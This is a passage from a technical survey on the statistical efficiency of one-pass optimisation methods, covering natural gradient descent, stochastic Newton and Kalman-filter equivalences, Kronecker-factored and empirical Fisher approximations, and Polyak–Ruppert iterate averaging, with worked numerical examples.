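and μ_k is the average of t(x) over the observations so far. This is the maximum likelihood estimate of μ. It is unbiased and meets the Cramér–Rao bound at every k, and none of the gaps in Amari's proof matter. If the model is wrong, the method still computes the exact empirical risk minimiser.

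This also shows that the shortcut is limited to families where, as with the Gaussian mean, one pass loses nothing anyway. In logistic regression, the matching function for mirror descent is the average of log(1 + exp(xᵀθ)) over all inputs, which again requires the input distribution. Converting μ back into θ also requires solving a system of d nonlinear equations at every step.

For a finite set of outcomes, Datar and Ay find that in mean coordinates the natural gradient points straight from the current probabilities to the target, as if the loss were half the squared distance between them. In continuous time without noise, the excess loss under natural gradient descent decays as e^(−2t). Ordinary gradient descent is faster than this in probability coordinates and slower in log-odds coordinates, and rescaling either set of coordinates can make it arbitrarily fast or slow. Natural gradient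 descent has an advantage when steps have finite length, because under the natural gradient the curvature is the same in every direction, so one step size suits them all.

### Curved parameter spaces

Some parameters do not form a vector space. A covariance matrix must be positive definite, and a rotation matrix must remain a rotation, so adding a step can produce an invalid parameter. The natural gradient extends to such spaces because F(θ) defines a Riemannian metric, a rule for measuring lengths near each point. Instead of adding the step to θ, an intrinsic method follows the geodesic that leaves θ in the direction of the step. A geodesic is the curved-space counterpart of a straight line.

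Bonnabel conjectured that this intrinsic version is also efficient, measured against a form of the Cramér–Rao bound that uses Fisher distance instead of the difference between parameters. Zhou and Said proved this to leading order for iterates that stay near θ*.

Take the variance v of Gaussian data with known mean zero. The Fisher information is 1/(2v²), so Fisher distance is proportional to the difference in log v. The natural gradient step is (x² − v)/k. Adding it gives the average of the squared observations, while following the geodesic gives

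v_k = v_{k−1} exp((x_k²/v_{k−1} − 1)/k).

The intrinsic update always stays positive, and for large k it nearly coincides with simple addition. But if the intrinsic method starts at v = 0.01 and the first observation is 1, v jumps to about 10⁴¹. It then shrinks only in proportion to 1/k, so recovery would take around 10⁴¹ observations. Simple addition would have moved v to exactly 1. Bonnabel proves that a modified method converges on spaces of this type, without assuming bounded iterates. The modified method divides each step by a function that grows with the size of the gradient and the distance from a reference point.

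### Fisher efficiency as path length

In *How Inefficient Is Natural Gradient Descent?*, Sharon and Kuhnle (2026) give the phrase "Fisher efficient" a new, unrelated meaning. They study an idealised method with infinitesimal steps and no noise, which moves in a straight line in mean coordinates. They divide the length of this path, measured in Fisher distance, by the length of the shortest path between the same endpoints, and call a family Fisher efficient if this ratio, R, is 1 for every pair of endpoints.

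They prove that, for families in which every straight line in mean coordinates stays inside the family, R is always 1 only if there is a single parameter or ψ is quadratic, as for Gaussians with a known covariance. For distributions on three or more outcomes, R can come arbitrarily close to π/(2√2) ≈ 1.11 but never reaches it. For products of scale families, such as d independent Gaussians with unknown variances, the worst-case R grows in proportion to √(log d), and R reached about 1.5 in their experiments. If each step may cover only a fixed small Fisher distance, an R of 1.5 means at least 50 per cent more steps than the shortest path requires.

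R does not measure statistical error. For a Gaussian with d unknown variances, mirror descent with step size 1/k estimates each variance by the average squared observation in that coordinate. This estimate meets the Cramér–Rao bound at every k, even though R is unbounded as d grows. For a Gaussian with known covariance, R is 1, but the error of natural gradient descent with a constant step size levels off above zero, so its statistical efficiency tends to zero as more data arrive.

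## Second-order methods that learn the curvature as they go

Amari's theorem assumes that F(θ) is a known function, but a one-pass method usually has to estimate the curvature from the same observations it uses to estimate θ. This looks circular, because the method needs the curvature at θ* to approach θ* efficiently, and that curvature depends on θ*.

The last iterate can still be efficient because small errors in the preconditioner barely affect the variance. With one parameter, steps that are 10 per cent too long add 0.8 per cent to the variance, and steps that are 10 per cent too short add 1.3 per cent. The curvature estimate has to converge, but it can do so slowly.

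### Preconditioners that converge

Consider the update

θ_k = θ_{k−1} − (1/k) C_{k−1} ∇ℓ(θ_{k−1}; x_k),

where the preconditioner C_{k−1} depends only on earlier observations. Leluc and Portier (2020), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Conditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that if C_k tends to a matrix C, the last iterate has the same limiting distribution as if the method had used C from the start. With C = H⁻¹, the last iterate therefore reaches the sandwich covariance.

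A 1998 theorem by Mariane Pelletier required C_k to approach its limit faster than the square root of the step size, which here means faster than 1/√k. An average of k noisy Hessians has an error of about 1/√k, so it narrowly misses this requirement. Leluc and Portier don't require any particular rate, so they can resolve the circularity in three steps.

1. The iterates converge to θ* for any preconditioners whose eigenvalues stay within certain bounds, however inaccurate the preconditioners are.
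2. Each observation supplies a Hessian, evaluated at the current iterate. Since the iterates converge to θ*, the average of these Hessians converges to H.
3. The inverse of that average converges to H⁻¹, so the theorem applies.

The expected loss need not be convex, but it must have a single stationary point and grow without limit far from it. Leluc and Portier add a small multiple of the identity, I/γ_k, to the average Hessian before inverting it, which caps the preconditioner's eigenvalues at γ_k. This cap is allowed to grow almost as fast as √k. It works only if the average Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, which a nonconvex loss does not guarantee far from θ*.

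In their experiments on ridge and logistic regression, the preconditioned method beat plain SGD and, on two small data sets, averaged SGD. These runs provide little evidence about efficiency on a stream, because they sampled repeatedly from stored data. The experiments also set γ_k proportional to √k, which is just outside the theorem's condition.

### Linear regression: the batch answer in one pass

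In linear regression with the loss (y − xᵀθ)²/2, the Hessian of one observation is xxᵀ, whatever θ is. Poor early values of θ therefore do not contaminate the estimate of the curvature. Start with a positive definite matrix M₀, add x_kx_kᵀ at each observation to get M_k, and update

θ_k = θ_{k−1} + M_k⁻¹ x_k (y_k − x_kᵀθ_{k−1}).

There is no step size to choose. M_k grows in proportion to k, so M_k⁻¹ is close to H⁻¹/k for large k. Multiplying the update by M_k, and using M_k − x_kx_kᵀ = M_{k−1}, gives

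M_kθ_k = M_{k−1}θ_{k−1} + x_k y_k.

Each observation simply adds x_k y_k to the product, so

θ_k = M_k⁻¹ (M₀θ₀ + x₁y₁ + … + x_k y_k).

This is the exact minimiser of the total squared loss plus the penalty ½(θ − θ₀)ᵀM₀(θ − θ₀). One pass reproduces the batch answer at every k, whether or not the model is correct. The penalty matters less as the data accumulate. Engineers call the method recursive least squares.

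Inverting M_k from scratch would take about d³ operations per observation. But M_k differs from M_{k−1} only by a matrix of rank one, and for such changes there is a formula:

(M + a xxᵀ)⁻¹ = M⁻¹ − a M⁻¹xxᵀM⁻¹ / (1 + a xᵀM⁻¹x).

It takes about d² operations. With a thousand parameters, that is of the order of a million operations per observation instead of a billion.

### Stochastic Newton for logistic regression

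In logistic regression, the Hessian of one observation is a·xxᵀ, where a = p(1 − p) and p is the predicted probability that y = 1. It still has rank one, but the weight a now depends on θ. In *An efficient stochastic Newton algorithm for parameter estimation in logistic regressions*, Bercu, Godichon and Portier (2019) handle each observation as follows.

1. Compute the predicted probability p_k from x_k and the current estimate θ_{k−1}.
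2. Set θ_k = θ_{k−1} + M_{k−1}⁻¹ x_k (y_k − p_k). The matrix comes from earlier observations only, so the step is, on average, a preconditioned gradient step on the expected loss.
3. Compute the weight p_k(1 − p_k). If it is below a floor of c·k^(−β), with c > 0 and β between 0 and ½, raise it to the floor.
4. Add this weight times x_kx_kᵀ to M_{k−1}, and update the inverse with the rank-one formula.

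Without the floor, the weights are tiny whenever the current θ gives probabilities very close to 0 or 1, so M_k hardly grows and the steps do not shrink. With the floor, the smallest eigenvalue of M_k grows at least as fast as k^(1−β). Because β is below ½, the squares of the effective step sizes have a finite sum, as in the Robbins–Monro conditions. The floor tends to zero, so M_k/k still converges to H.

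Bercu and colleagues prove that √k times the error tends to a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹, which equals the Fisher bound because they assume the model is correct. The proof requires inputs with finite fourth moments and an invertible H. M_k also gives confidence regions without extra computation, since (θ_k − θ*)ᵀM_k(θ_k − θ*) tends to a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom.

Their simulation has ten inputs and an intercept, and the eigenvalues of H range from 0.00044 to 0.124. Plain SGD with steps of c/k reaches the 1/k rate only if c exceeds about 1,130, but it is stable from the first step only if c is below about 16. Over 400 runs of 5,000 observations each, the Newton methods had much smaller errors than SGD with a cross-validated step size, and averaging the SGD iterates did not help.

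Even an estimator that attains the bound would have a total mean squared error of about 1.3 in this problem (the sum of the inverse eigenvalues divided by 5,000). The starting matrix also affects the results. The simulation used M₀ = I, and in the flattest direction each observation adds only about 0.00044 to M_k, so the identity counts as roughly 2,260 observations. It still makes up about 30 per cent of M_k in that direction at the end of the run. The errors at 5,000 observations therefore depend partly on how close the runs started to θ*.

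The version without the floor performed just as well. Bercu and colleagues could not prove that this version converges, but they call the floor "artificial and useless" in practice and warn that a badly chosen c can do harm. Peggy Cénac, Antoine Godichon-Baggioni and Bruno Portier later extended the approach to nonlinear regression, and *An hybrid stochastic Newton algorithm for logistic regression* (2025) returned to the logistic case.

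### The same algorithm as a Kalman filter

The extended Kalman filter is an engineering method for tracking a changing state. It describes the state by a Gaussian distribution and updates the mean and covariance matrix P_k after each measurement. To estimate a fixed parameter θ, one treats it as a state that never changes.

Yann Ollivier proves in *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* that this filter is identical to an online version of natural gradient descent. The online version keeps a running estimate F̂_k of the Fisher information:

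F̂_k = (1 − γ_k) F̂_{k−1} + γ_k F(θ_{k−1}; x_k),

θ_k = θ_{k−1} − η_k F̂_k⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ_{k−1}; x_k, y_k).

Here F(θ; x) is the Fisher information for the single input x, with the output y drawn from the model. If η_k = γ_k = 1/(k + 1) and F̂₀ = P₀⁻¹, the two algorithms produce the same θ_k at every step, and P_k = F̂_k⁻¹/(k + 1). The theorem covers any smooth model that predicts the mean of an exponential family, including neural networks that do so. For logistic regression, (k + 1)F̂_k is the matrix M_k, so the stochastic Newton method without a floor is also the same algorithm.

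The Kalman filter gives a statistical meaning to both the starting matrix and the step size of natural gradient descent. The starting matrix acts as a prior, with P₀ representing the uncertainty in θ₀. A step size of 1/(k + k₀) corresponds to a prior with the weight of k₀ observations and no discounting of older data. In neural networks, the starting weights of a unit with n inputs usually have variance 1/n, so Ollivier suggests putting n on the diagonal of F̂₀ and reports that this worked well in small experiments.

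Such a prior would have prevented natural gradient descent from failing on the coin, where a first toss of 0 moved the log-odds from 6 to about −398. If the matrix M starts at 1, the same toss raises it to about 1.0025 and lowers the log-odds by 0.995, to about 5.

Larger steps correspond to a filter that gives less weight to older observations. With a constant step η, the filter multiplies the weight of all past observations by 1 − η whenever a new one arrives, so natural gradient descent with constant steps in effect uses only recent data. The correspondence also suggests setting γ_k = η_k, so that the matrix and the parameters discount old data at the same rate. Ollivier regards this as only a good starting point, because F̂ has many more entries than θ and may benefit from retaining older data for longer.

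The equivalence is exact, but it does not prove efficiency. The filter computes the exact Bayesian posterior for linear models with Gaussian noise, but only approximates it for other models. Ollivier notes that steps of 1/(k + 1) are often much too short when a run starts far from θ*.

### Censored observations and dependent data

The results so far assume independent observations. This assumption fails in control systems, because the controller chooses the next input in response to earlier outputs. *Asymptotically Efficient Online Learning for Censored Regression Models Under Non-I.I.D Data* (Zhang and Guo, 2023) shows that the Cramér–Rao bound can be reached without independence.

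Their model is linear regression with Gaussian noise of known variance. The instrument records the exact output only when it falls between two known limits. Otherwise, it records only whether the output was too low or too high. If the two limits are equal, it records only which side of that value the output fell on.

Censoring half of the outputs can discard much less than half of the information. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the instrument censors every output below zero. At an input whose expected output before censoring is zero, the instrument censors half of the outputs, but an observation carries on average 82 per cent of the information it would carry without censoring. If the instrument recorded only whether the output was above or below zero, an observation would carry 64 per cent, as the sign did in the earlier example of absolute error.

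The algorithm maintains two estimates of θ. It updates the first with cautious steps, based on the least and greatest slopes that the expected score can have, and projects it onto a known ball. This guarantees convergence but uses the data inefficiently. For the second estimate, the algorithm treats the score at the first estimate as a noisy measurement of θ. The expected value of this score is a known, increasing function of xᵀθ, so the algorithm can update the second estimate with a weighted version of recursive least squares, using the first estimate to calculate the function's slope and the noise variance. As both estimates converge, the weight on each xxᵀ tends to the Fisher information that the observation carries about xᵀθ.

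The bound for dependent data is the inverse of the total Fisher information, which need not grow in proportion to k. Zhang and Guo prove convergence if the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of all xxᵀ grows faster than log k, which is the weakest known condition under which ordinary least squares converges. To prove that the covariance itself, and not only the limiting distribution, reaches the bound, they need the smallest eigenvalue of the sum's expected value to grow at least as fast as some power of k above ½, and the sum's random fluctuations to be small enough. With independent data, the eigenvalue grows in proportion to k. If it grows only as k^0.6, the errors shrink much more slowly than 1/√k, but the algorithm still matches the bound to leading order.

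### What diagonal and low-rank matrices lose

A model with a million parameters has a curvature matrix with 10¹² entries, too many to update at every observation. Large models therefore need cheaper approximations. If an approximation converges to something other than H, the last iterate keeps a fixed loss of efficiency that more data cannot remove. (Averaging the iterates changes this. An and Huo (2026), in *When Does Dynamic Preconditioning Preserve the Polyak-Ruppert CLT?*, show that the preconditioner of an averaged method need not even converge, provided that it changes slowly enough.)

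A diagonal matrix corrects for the scale of each parameter but ignores correlations. Suppose a correctly specified model has two parameters, and F has ones on the diagonal and ρ elsewhere. The diagonal of F is the identity, so the method reduces to plain SGD. The true curvatures are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. With steps of 1/k and ρ = 0.4, the excess loss is 44 per cent above the bound. At ρ = 0.5, the method loses the 1/k rate. Longer steps of c/k restore the rate, but at ρ = 0.9 even the best c, about 6.1, needs almost four times as much data as an efficient method.

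*Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) constructs an extreme case in which one group of inputs is perfectly correlated and another is uncorrelated. Every diagonal entry of the curvature matrix is 1, but the curvature is 100 along the direction that weights a hundred correlated inputs equally. The paper also shows that dividing the gradient by the square root of the diagonal can work better than dividing it by the diagonal when the coordinates do not match the true directions of curvature.

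A low-rank matrix keeps the few directions in which the gradients vary most and treats all the others alike. *Topmoumoute Online Natural Gradient Algorithm* (Le Roux, Manzagol and Bengio, 2007) used fewer than five such directions for networks with tens of thousands of parameters, with about the same computation per example as SGD. This version performed only as well as SGD and was sensitive to its settings.

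They also measured how much of the gradients' second-moment matrix each approximation misses in a network with 2,176 parameters. The diagonal alone misses 80 per cent of the sum of squared entries. Using one block for each unit's incoming weights misses 35 per cent while keeping only 1.7 per cent of the entries. These percentages do not translate directly into efficiency, because efficiency depends on the matrix's inverse, where the smallest eigenvalues matter most.

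### Kronecker factors

For a layer that multiplies its input z by a weight matrix, the gradient for one example is δzᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The layer's exact Fisher matrix contains the average of every product of an entry of δδᵀ with an entry of zzᵀ. K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse published in 2015, averages δδᵀ and zzᵀ separately, then approximates each entry of the Fisher matrix by the product of an entry from each average. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, this reduces the number of entries to store from 10¹² to two million. To precondition the gradient, K-FAC multiplies it on the left by the inverse of the average of δδᵀ and on the right by the inverse of the average of zzᵀ. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) calls K-FAC one of the most prominent curvature approximations in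 deep learning, and lists uses beyond training, such as pruning models and tracing predictions back to training data.

The approximation is exact if δδᵀ and zzᵀ are uncorrelated, but they are correlated even in logistic regression. There the approximation replaces the average of a·xxᵀ with the average of a times the average of xxᵀ. This overstates the curvature in the direction of θ, because a is small when xᵀθ is far from zero. With standard Gaussian inputs and a θ* of length 1, the true curvature in that direction is 70 per cent of the approximation, and an update with steps of 1/k has an excess loss there 23 per cent above the bound. With a θ* of length 2, the true curvature is only 40 per cent of the approximation. Because this is below one half, the excess loss in that direction falls more slowly than 1/k. For these inputs, the approximation is correct in directions perpendicular to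 θ*.

The usual Kronecker form involves further approximations when applied to language models. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) shows that, for a transformer layer, this form drops the curvature that links different tokens of a text and replaces the separate curvatures at each token with their average. The form should be more accurate when the loss does not couple the tokens.

### The empirical Fisher

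The Fisher information F averages over outputs drawn from the model. Many programs use the observed outputs instead, because they have already computed the gradients for them. The result is called the empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) point out in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that it is not a sample estimate of F, since the observed outputs do not come from the model.

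At θ*, the empirical Fisher estimates the gradient noise covariance S. For a correctly specified model S equals H, so a preconditioner that converges to S⁻¹ loses no efficiency in the limit. For a misspecified model, the empirical Fisher can do much worse than the true Fisher information. In the earlier regression with input-dependent noise, natural gradient descent with the true Fisher reaches the sandwich variance. But S is three times H in that example, so the empirical Fisher makes the steps a third of the right length, and the mean squared error falls only as k^(−2/3).

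A model can predict well and still be misspecified. In Kunstner and colleagues' logistic regression examples, the misspecified models classified at least 85 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 73 per cent for the correct one.

Far from θ*, the empirical Fisher can be a poor preconditioner even for a correct model, because it contains the square of the average gradient. Take a regression with one standard Gaussian input, noise of variance 1 and an error of 10 in θ. The average gradient is 10 and the empirical Fisher is 3 × 10² + 1 = 301. A full step using the empirical Fisher therefore covers only 0.3 per cent of the distance to θ*, whereas a natural gradient step covers all of it. In experiments on three small data sets, Kunstner and colleagues found that the empirical Fisher worked well on one, but on another some of its steps pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient. Martens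 notes that using the empirical Fisher keeps the approximate invariance to changes of parameters, but that some of the theory of natural gradient descent no longer applies.

Kunstner and colleagues recommend sampling one output from the model for each input and using its gradient, which gives an unbiased estimate of F with the same amount of computation. They suggest that the empirical Fisher succeeds in practice because it shortens steps in noisy directions rather than because it measures curvature. The empirical Fisher remains in use. For example, the optimiser in *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) computes its Kronecker factors from observed labels, although the paper calls the distinction between the empirical Fisher and F essential wherever the model's predictions do not match the data.

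### Steps and data in language models

Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, measured how much worse such approximations perform than the full Gauss–Newton matrix in transformers with up to 150 million parameters. The full matrix equals the Fisher information for their training loss. To avoid storing it, they replaced the network with a linear approximation at each step and minimised the resulting quadratic loss with a standard optimiser.

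With very large batches, training with the full matrix reached the target loss in 54 steps. A version that ignored curvature between layers took 78 steps, and SOAP, one of the best current optimisers with Kronecker-factored statistics, took 292. Most of the gap therefore comes from approximations within layers.

These are step counts, but Fisher efficiency depends on the number of observations. When every method trained on the same 3 billion tokens, SOAP and the full matrix ended with similar losses for batches of up to 4 million tokens, and the full matrix was clearly better only for larger batches. For these models, accurate curvature estimates mainly allow fewer and larger steps, and they save little data at ordinary batch sizes.

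Even with exact curvature, it can be hard to choose the length of a large step. Bhattacharjee, Campbell and Shome (2026), in *The cost of useful natural gradient updates*, consider a single step that may change the model's distribution by no more than a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence. They construct distributions on four outcomes that have the same gradient, Fisher information and natural gradient but share no acceptable step length. The distributions differ in the probability of one very rare outcome, which hardly affects the curvature at the start but dominates after a long step. In their example, the step length calculated from the curvature is more than 450 times too long. Finding a good length takes about as many observations as estimating that outcome's probability. In tests on the final layers of classifiers, stopping at an estimated limit on the divergence succeeded in about half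 of the trials, and leaving a 10 per cent margin raised this to over 93 per cent.

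## Averaging the iterates: how a first-order method reaches the bound

A one-pass method can also become efficient without learning the curvature. It runs plain SGD with steps too long for the last iterate to be accurate, and returns the average of all the iterates. This average reaches the sandwich covariance without estimating, storing or inverting a matrix.

David Ruppert described the method in a 1988 technical report, whose title, *Efficient Estimations from a Slowly Convergent Robbins–Monro Process*, sums up the idea. Boris Polyak proposed it independently, and he and Anatoli Juditsky published the standard proof in 1992. The step at observation k is

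η_k = c k^(−a), with c > 0 and a strictly between 1/2 and 1,

and the output is the average of the points at which SGD evaluated its gradients,

θ̄_k = (θ₀ + θ₁ + … + θ_{k−1})/k.

Under conditions given below, √k(θ̄_k − θ*) tends to a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance H⁻¹SH⁻¹. To leading order, the average therefore has covariance H⁻¹SH⁻¹/k and excess loss tr(H⁻¹S)/(2k), the same as the empirical risk minimiser. With the log-likelihood loss of a correctly specified model, these become F⁻¹/k and d/(2k), so the method is Fisher efficient.

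With averaging, the constant c can be any positive number, whereas the last iterate of SGD with steps c/k needs c to exceed 1/(2λ_min), which nobody knows in advance. Averaging requires memory for one more vector and about d extra operations per observation, because the new average is the old one plus (θ_k − θ̄_k)/(k + 1). The average does not affect the SGD run.

### Summing the updates

Suppose first that the loss is quadratic and that the gradient noise does not depend on θ. With e_j = θ_j − θ* for the error and ξ_j for the noise, as before, the SGD update is e_j = e_{j−1} − η_j(He_{j−1} + ξ_j). Solving for the term that contains H gives

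He_{j−1} = (e_{j−1} − e_j)/η_j − ξ_j.

With a constant step α, add this equation over the first k observations. The differences telescope, leaving only the first and last errors. Dividing by k and multiplying by H⁻¹ gives

θ̄_k − θ* = −H⁻¹ξ̄_k + H⁻¹(e₀ − e_k)/(αk),

where ξ̄_k is the average of the k noise terms. The first term on the right has covariance exactly H⁻¹SH⁻¹/k, and it is also the leading term in the error of the empirical risk minimiser. In the second term, e₀ is fixed and e_k fluctuates over a region of fixed size, so the whole term is of order 1/k and becomes negligible beside an error of order 1/√k.

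If the steps shrink, the differences carry unequal weights 1/η_j and no longer cancel completely. Rearranging their sum gives

e₀/η₁ − e_k/η_k + Σ (1/η_{j+1} − 1/η_j) e_j,

with j running from 1 to k − 1. The typical size of e_j is j^(−a/2), while 1/η_j grows as j^a and its increments as j^(a−1). The second and third parts are therefore of order k^(a/2). Dividing by k and multiplying by √k turns this into k^(−(1−a)/2), which vanishes if a is below 1.

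A fixed preconditioner changes only the remainder in these formulas, so it affects how soon the average reaches its limiting accuracy but not the limiting accuracy itself. Preconditioners that keep changing, as in Adam, need a separate argument.

### Why the step size drops out

Longer steps make each iterate noisier, but Martens explains that they also make successive iterates less correlated, so averaging removes more of the noise. The two effects cancel exactly in the limit, so longer steps do not make the average noisier.

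One parameter and a constant step are enough to check this. The variance of a late iterate is αS/(H(2 − αH)), as found earlier for constant steps, and the correlation between iterates m steps apart is (1 − αH)^m. For a long run, the variance of the average is the variance of one iterate, divided by k and multiplied by the sum of the correlations at all positive and negative lags. That sum is (2 − αH)/(αH), so

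variance of the average ≈ αS/(H(2 − αH)) · (2 − αH)/(αH) / k = S/(H²k).

If H = S = 1 and α = 0.01, each iterate has a variance of about 0.005, but averaging over 199 successive iterates is only as effective as averaging over one independent draw. With α = 0.1, the variance is about 0.053, and 19 successive iterates are equivalent to one independent draw. With α = 1, each iterate in the Gaussian mean problem is the latest observation, so the average of the iterates is the sample mean, apart from the starting point.

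The running average can also be read as a Newton method. When observation k + 1 arrives, the average moves by −(θ̄_k − θ_k)/(k + 1). For a quadratic loss, the SGD iterate θ_k fluctuates around θ*, so θ̄_k − θ_k is roughly θ̄_k − θ*. This difference equals H⁻¹∇L(θ̄_k), the gradient at the average preconditioned with the inverse Hessian. The average therefore approximately follows the efficient update with steps of 1/k, plus noise, without explicitly inverting the Hessian.

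*True Asymptotic Natural Gradient Optimization* (Ollivier, 2017) turns this observation into an algorithm called TANGO. TANGO keeps a velocity v alongside θ and uses stochastic gradient steps on v to solve Fv = ∇L(θ), whose solution is the natural gradient. On quadratic losses, TANGO is averaged SGD with some extra noise. On other losses, it follows the natural gradient path as its step size for θ tends to zero, while averaged SGD can take a very different path. Ollivier shows this by fitting the mean and variance of a Gaussian, starting from mean 0 on data with mean 10. The natural gradient first increases the variance, which lets the mean move faster.

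### Conditions for other losses

Most losses are not quadratic, and the gradient noise usually depends on θ. Both facts add a term to the sum of the updates.

The extra noise away from θ* has mean zero given the past, and its variance shrinks as the iterates converge, so its average is negligible compared with that of the noise at θ*. The error from the gradient's curvature is harder to control because it does not average to zero. At distance ‖e_j‖ from θ*, the mean gradient differs from He_j by an amount of order ‖e_j‖², or j^(−a). The average of these differences is of order k^(−a), so multiplying by √k gives k^(1/2−a), which vanishes only if a exceeds 1/2.

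Chen, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Online Statistical Inference for Stochastic Optimization via Kiefer-Wolfowitz Methods*, set out a convenient version of the full conditions:

- The expected loss has continuous second derivatives, with curvatures between two positive constants.
- The gradient from one observation is correct on average, and its noise has a finite moment of some order above two, which may grow with the distance from θ*.
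- The second derivatives for a single observation vary smoothly with θ, in a mean-square sense.
- The step exponent a lies strictly between 1/2 and 1.

The first condition excludes logistic regression, whose curvature tends to zero far from θ*. Chen and colleagues note that this condition can be replaced by positive curvature near θ* and weaker assumptions elsewhere, which logistic regression satisfies. A singular H is a more serious problem because H⁻¹ does not exist. None of the conditions requires the model to be correct. Kushner and Yang (1993), in *Stochastic approximation with averaging of the iterates*, extended the result to more general noise processes.

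*Statistical Inference for Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Zeroth-Order Stochastic Gradient Algorithm* (Jin, Xiao and Balasubramanian, 2021) reproduces Polyak and Juditsky's more general condition on the steps. The relative change from one step to the next must be small compared with the step itself, and the sum of η_j^((1+λ)/2)/√j must be finite. Here λ measures the smoothness of the loss: the mean gradient may differ from the linear term He by at most a multiple of ‖e‖^(1+λ). For steps of ck^(−a), the relative change is about a/k, which is small compared with k^(−a) only if a < 1. The sum is finite only if a > 1/(1 + λ), so a must exceed 1/2 for a loss with a smoothly varying Hessian (λ = 1) and 2/3 when λ = 1/2.

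### What happens at a = 1 and a = 1/2

Steps of c/k are too short for averaging to work fully. With one parameter, the errors of successive iterates stay correlated over a fixed fraction of the run, and the variance of the average is

2cH/(2cH − 1) times S/(H²k),

provided that cH exceeds 1/2. At cH = 1, averaging doubles the variance. The last iterate already weights all observations equally there, and averaging mixes it with earlier estimates based on less data, as in the unit-ball example. Averaging improves on the last iterate only if cH is above 2.

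Averaging loses little efficiency in directions where the steps are long. The earlier example had curvatures of 1 and 100 and steps of 1/(k + 100), where the offset of 100 keeps the early iterates from exploding. Ignoring the effect of the starting point, averaging reduces the excess loss in a long run from 25.6/k to 1.5/k, while the bound is 1/k. The remaining inefficiency comes almost entirely from the flat direction, where the curvature is 1.

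For exponents below 1, the variance on a quadratic exceeds its limit by a fraction of roughly 1/(2cHk^(1−a)), which shrinks as k grows. In the same example, with a = 3/4, c = 1 and steps capped at 0.01, the part of the average's excess loss due to noise is about 1 per cent above the bound after a million observations, whereas the last iterate's excess loss is still about 800 times the bound. Without the cap, the first steps would be far too long for the steep direction, and the resulting errors would dominate the average of all iterates.

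At a = 1/2, the variance is right, but the average can have a bias of order 1/√k, the same order as its random error. For example, suppose SGD estimates the log-odds of a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.1. With steps of ck^(−1/2), √k times the error has a standard deviation of about 3.3 and is centred on −0.4c instead of zero. This bias adds 1.4 per cent to the mean squared error if c = 1 and 36 per cent if c = 5, however long the run. On a quadratic loss there is no such bias, and any exponent between 0 and 1 gives the right limit.

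Avetisyan and colleagues quote a bound that contains both failures. It limits the difference between the distribution of √k(θ̄_k − θ*) and its Gaussian limit, measured by the largest discrepancy in the probability of any convex region. Up to a constant, the bound is

k^(−1/2) + k^(−(a−1/2)) + k^(−(1−a)).

The second term stops shrinking at a = 1/2 and the third at a = 1. The two balance at a = 3/4.

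### A misprint in a standard reference

Martens' paper is a common source for the result of Polyak and Juditsky, but two of its formulas need correcting. One gives the covariance of the average as H^(−1/2)SH^(−1/2)/(k + 1), where both exponents should be −1. For a Gaussian mean with known variance 4 and the log-likelihood loss, H and S are both 1/4. The misprinted formula then gives a variance of about 1/k, but the sample mean has variance 4/k, and no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance.

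The paper also gives the excess loss as tr(H⁻¹S)/(k + 1), which is twice the true value. The quadratic expansion of the loss has a factor of ½, so the leading term is tr(H⁻¹S)/(2k). Without this factor, averaged SGD would appear only 50 per cent efficient, because Martens gives an excess loss of about d/k for averaged SGD and d/(2k) for natural gradient descent. Both have an excess loss of d/(2k). Martens also proves that, for constant steps on a quadratic, the noise contributes at most tr(H⁻¹S)/(k + 1). This upper bound is correct, but for long runs it is twice as large as necessary.

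### Constant steps

On a quadratic loss with fixed noise, averaging makes SGD efficient even if the steps never shrink, as the telescoping sum showed. This helps because long steps quickly reduce the influence of the starting point. But for most models the loss isn't quadratic and the noise isn't fixed, and violating each assumption has a different effect.

Linear regression has a quadratic loss, but its gradient noise depends on θ. With inputs x, output noise ε and parameter error e, the gradient is xxᵀe − xε. The first term varies between observations unless e is zero, so the gradient is noisy even without output noise. This extra noise disappears as e tends to zero under shrinking steps, but persists under a constant step because e keeps fluctuating. Avetisyan and colleagues note that it can then add a correction to the limiting covariance that depends on the step size.

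The correction has a simple form for d independent standard Gaussian inputs and output noise of variance 1. Solving for the variance at which the iterates settle, and adding the extra noise it causes, shows that the covariance of the average is

(2 − α)/(2 − (d + 2)α)

times the bound. For one parameter and α = 0.1, this is 1.12. For a hundred parameters, it is 1.05 at α = 0.001 and 2.03 at α = 0.01, so in the latter case the method needs twice as much data as least squares. At α = 2/102, or about 0.02, the variance of the iterates becomes infinite.

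A loss that is not quadratic makes the average converge to the wrong point. The iterates scatter around θ* over a region whose size depends on α, and the mean gradient over that region is zero only if the region's centre is off θ*. With one parameter, let T be the third derivative of the expected loss at θ*. For small α, the bias is about

−αTS/(4H²).

For the coin with probability p and steps in log-odds, the bias is −α(1 − 2p)/4. With p = 0.1 and α = 0.1 it is −0.02, which equals in size the standard deviation of an efficient estimate after about 28,000 tosses. Beyond that, the bias is larger than the standard deviation, and more data mostly reduce the standard deviation.

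In this example, averaging the predicted probabilities instead of the log-odds avoids the bias. Each update changes the log-odds by α times the difference between the outcome and the predicted probability. Summing the updates shows that the average predicted probability equals the fraction of 1s, apart from a term of order 1/k. This average is therefore an efficient estimate of p, although averaging the log-odds from the same run does not give one.

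Ollivier constructs an extreme case without noise. The loss is |θ| outside the interval from −α/2 to α/2, and its minimum is somewhere inside. If gradient descent with step size α starts at an odd multiple of α/2, it moves towards the interval and then jumps back and forth between its two ends. The average of the iterates tends to 0 wherever the minimum is, because the method never evaluates a gradient inside the interval.

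The usual remedy for this bias is to shrink the step size during training. Richardson–Romberg extrapolation instead combines the averages from two runs, with constant step sizes α and 2α, to cancel the leading part of the bias.

### Constant momentum

Many training programs use momentum, which replaces the gradient with a moving average of recent gradients:

m_j = γm_{j−1} + (1 − γ)∇ℓ(θ_{j−1}; x_j), θ_j = θ_{j−1} − αm_j.

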